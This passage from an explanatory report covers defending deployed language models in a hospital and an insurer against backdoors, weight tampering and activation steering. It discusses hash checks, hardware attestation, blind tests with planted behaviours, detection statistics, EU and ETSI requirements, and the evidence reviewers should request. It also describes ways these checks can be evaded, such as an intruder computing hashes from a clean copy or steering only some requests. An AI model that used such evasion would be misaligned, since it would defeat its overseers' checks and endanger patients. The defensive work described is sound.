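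The hospital can look for a bias by comparing its model with one from an unrelated developer, but detecting a small bias takes a lot of data. Suppose a clean model recommends a certain drug in 20% of its summaries and a tampered one does so in 22%. If the two models summarise different patients' notes, the hospital would need about 6,500 summaries from each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both models the same notes would reduce that number. A difference would not show which model is wrong, so a clinician would have to judge that.

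### Checking what the server is running

Checks on a model's files are useful only if the server runs those files and nothing else changes the output. Banerjee and Aarne's definition of AI integrity therefore includes the infrastructure that runs a model, along with its weights and training data.

A matching hash shows that the file on disk is the approved one, but the software may load a different file, attach an adapter afterwards or round the weights as it loads them. The hospital's loader should compute the hash from the bytes it is about to use, and refuse to start if the hash is wrong. Once the model is running, a separate machine can request the hash of a randomly chosen block of weights in the server's memory, combined with a new random number so that the server can't reuse an old answer. This catches accidents and simple tampering, but an intruder with full control of the server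 could keep a clean copy of the weights and compute the correct hashes from it.

The hospital can also run the approved files on a second, isolated server, send both servers the same prompts and compare their next-token probabilities. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the hospital first has to measure how much the outputs of two clean servers normally differ. This comparison can reveal steering as well as altered weights. It fails if the intruder steers only certain requests and the test prompts are not among them.

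Controlling the code that can alter activations is more reliable than looking for its effects. Many programs for running models accept hooks, small functions that run between layers and can read or change the activations. Probes and legitimate steering may depend on them, so the hospital may not be able to ban hooks altogether. It can instead:

- build the serving software into a signed, read-only package that contains only approved hooks;
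- require a second person to approve every change to that package;
- give administrators no means of editing code on a running server;
- have the software list every hook, adapter, template and steering vector when it starts, and stop if it finds one that is not on the approved list.

An intruder who replaces the whole package can also replace the code that makes these checks. Hardware attestation addresses this by moving the first check out of the software. A security chip, or a protected part of the processor, hashes the software as it starts and signs the result with a key that the software cannot read. A separate machine verifies the signature and compares the hashes with the approved values. It releases the key that decrypts the model's weights only if the hashes match, so altered software never receives a usable model.

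Attestation could also help the insurer, which cannot inspect its provider's servers. The provider could publish the hashes of its approved software and model, and the insurer's software could require a newly signed report before sending any claims letters. The insurer would then know which version it was using without seeing the weights, though it would still have to trust the provider's choice of version.

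A valid report, like a signature, identifies the software but does not show that it is safe. The chip usually takes its measurements at start-up, so they stay the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw in the running program. They also cover only what the designers included. A report on the main processor does not cover the graphics processor that holds the activations, and a steering vector loaded after the measurement will not appear in the report unless the approved software measures it too. The operator also has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and someone with physical access to the machine may be able to extract the signing key.

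### A blind test with planted behaviours

The hospital can test how well its defences work together by having an independent team give the defenders a mixture of clean and altered models without saying which are which. The defenders then have to find the altered ones and limit the damage from any they miss.

Versions of this idea already have support. Zeng and colleagues advise model hubs and vendors to test agent platforms against backdoored models as well as prompt injection. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises, organised by the US government, in which private security companies try to poison frontier models. A hospital or a software company could run a smaller test under these rules:

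1. Before the test, the independent team records which models it altered, how it altered them and what will count as detection. A third person keeps the record until the defenders have given their verdicts.
2. The planted behaviours are harmless but varied. They might include a fixed phrase, a command that only contacts a test server, and a preference for a fictional drug. The last one matters because an output filter is unlikely to recognise it.
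3. The clean models go through similar amounts of ordinary fine-tuning, compression and file handling. Otherwise the defenders could pick out the altered models by their file dates, or by the mere fact that someone had trained them.
4. The developers of the defences may practise on some tampering methods but never see examples of others.
5. The alterations cover each part of the system that someone could change, including adapters, chat templates and activations as well as the main weights.
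6. The defenders deploy every model they have cleared in a copy of the real system, with invented patients and useless passwords. The independent team then sets off the planted behaviours at times it does not announce.

Under the sixth rule, the team tests both the detectors and the limits on the agent. If a planted command runs but cannot reach the test server, the detectors have failed but the network restriction has worked. Afterwards, the team should delete the altered models or store them where nobody could deploy one by mistake.

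The results should show each tampering method separately. The next table gives invented results for 80 models.

| Models | Number | Flagged | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered by methods used in development | 20 | 18 | 90% | 68–99% |
| Altered by methods kept out of development | 20 | 9 | 45% | 23–68% |
| Clean | 40 | 2 | 5% | 1–17% |

The most important result is that the defences caught only 45% of the models altered in unfamiliar ways, which a combined detection rate of 68% would hide. The 45% figure better indicates how well the defences would work against an attacker who uses a new method. The 91.4% detection rate reported earlier for edited neurons belongs with the first row, because the detector had trained on other edits of the same kind.

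Estimating the false positive rate convincingly takes many more clean models. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, the defenders would have to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm. That may be feasible for small adapters but not for large checkpoints. Several hospitals could share one set of test models, as long as the answers stayed secret. Once developers have tuned their defences on the set, it no longer measures how well those defences work against something new.

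The team should also measure how much the defences harm performance on clean models. It can run the same tasks with the defences on and off, then compare the quality of complete summaries, the share of harmless requests blocked and the share of agent tasks finished. A defence that catches every planted behaviour but blocks one summary in ten may be worse for patients than a less sensitive one.

Response time should run from the first harmful action until someone has stopped the agent and cancelled its credentials. Suppose the agent misbehaves at 10:00, the alarm sounds at 10:04, a member of staff reads it at 10:40 and the agent stops at 10:45. If the agent takes one action every ten seconds, it takes 24 actions before the alarm and 270 in total before it stops. A faster detector would make little difference, because most of the delay comes after the alarm. Suspending the agent automatically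 at the alarm would prevent most of the actions, but every false alarm would also interrupt the agent's work.

### What 3,000 tests without a failure mean

Suppose the hospital sends its model 3,000 test requests and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − f)ⁿ. The upper limit with 95% confidence is the value of f at which this chance falls to 5%:

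f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 tests, the limit is about 0.1%. (The limits given earlier for a repaired backdoor were the upper ends of two-sided intervals, which are slightly higher. By that method the limit here would be 0.12%.)

A failure rate just below 0.1% could still mean almost ten failures a day in a system that handles 10,000 requests a day. The calculation also requires independent tests that resemble real use. Sending 300 prompts ten times each produces 3,000 answers but tests only 300 situations. If all the prompts are short notes from one ward, the limit does not apply to long notes from another.

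The result does not cover triggers that were absent from the tests, and ordinary tests will probably miss a rare one. If a backdoor works every time but its trigger appears in only one ordinary request in 100,000, the overall failure rate is 0.001%. The statement that the rate is below 0.1% is then true despite the backdoor. But an attacker who can send requests can include the trigger whenever they like.

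The hospital should therefore report the failure rate on ordinary requests separately from the results of the trigger search and the blind test. It should say where the requests came from and which kinds of tampering the search and test covered. Testing more ordinary requests will tighten the limit on the failure rate but add little to the other results.

### What official documents ask for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide published in March 2025 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines common terms, classifies attacks on AI systems, and describes ways to reduce them and the limits of those methods. The guide is voluntary and does not recommend how much risk an organisation should accept, so an operator cannot pass or fail it. Its index of attacks on generative AI includes backdoor poisoning and model poisoning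 but has no entry for altering activations while a model runs, so an operator who used the index as a checklist could overlook steering.

A European standard, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), comes closer to a set of requirements. Its 13 principles range from design to the disposal of old models. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* reported that an earlier specification of the same name expanded its 13 principles into 72 items that an organisation can track.

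Several of the standard's principles match measures described here: tracking and protecting assets, securing infrastructure and the supply chain, documenting models, appropriate testing, and monitoring the system's behaviour. A blind test would be one way to meet the testing principle. The standard's glossary defines data poisoning but not backdoors or steering, so the operator should name the latter two when planning the tests. A companion document explains how to assess whether a system conforms to the standard.

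Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will be binding only for systems that the law classes as high-risk. It requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and their instructions for use to include accuracy figures. Where appropriate, security measures must "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks that include data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the full text.

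The article does not mention activations, but it also requires systems to be resilient against unauthorised outsiders who exploit weaknesses to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. This seems to cover an intruder who steers a model through a flaw in the serving software, but it may not cover an authorised administrator who does the same, so insiders need separate attention. The article does not set a minimum detection rate or require blind testing. The legal and technical analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal challenges in these provisions and possible difficulties in implementing them.

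Article 15 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the article's start to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for systems under the product-safety laws in Annex I. High-risk systems already on the market by then generally must comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. The hospital's summariser is covered only if its intended purpose puts it in one of the two high-risk groups.

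The technical detail is also missing. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows harmonised standards, which are written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Following the ETSI standard may be good preparation, but it does not yet give a system that presumption.

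### Evidence a reviewer should ask to see

Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide from a German research institute, lists evidence such as documented error rates, robustness reports, security tests and an alert system for unusual behaviour. An operator could produce all of this without ever having tested a tampered model. Someone judging whether a system is protected against backdoors and steering should also ask for:

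- **Access:** a dated list of everyone who can change each part of the system, including suppliers, and a record of changes since the last review.
- **Identity of the model:** the signed record of the approved files, and a start-up log showing that the server loaded those files and no others. If the operator uses attestation, the reviewer should see which components it measures.
- **Model audits:** the results of the weight comparison and trigger search, with the exact checkpoint, the methods and the planted behaviours they could have found.
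- **Tests of the deployed version:** safety and ability scores with the same compression, adapters, steering and output filters that users will encounter.
- **Real permissions:** the agent's access rights and permitted network addresses, exported from the systems that enforce them. A written policy shows only what someone intended.
- **Approvals:** examples of the approval screen, and the share of planted bad requests that staff rejected. A record of thousands of approvals and no rejections could mean that every request was safe or that nobody was reading them.
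- **Blind-test results:** separate detection rates for familiar and unfamiliar tampering methods, the false positive rate, the number of models behind each figure and the effect on ordinary work.
- **Response drill:** a timed record of staff stopping the agent, cancelling its credentials and restoring a trusted model.
- **Known gaps:** the kinds of tampering that nobody tested, and the name of the person who accepted the remaining risk.

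The insurer will have to get much of this from its provider. If the provider won't share the details, the insurer can ask for an independent auditor's report that states what the auditor examined. The insurer can still produce its own evidence about permissions, approvals and response times, because those depend on how it uses the model.
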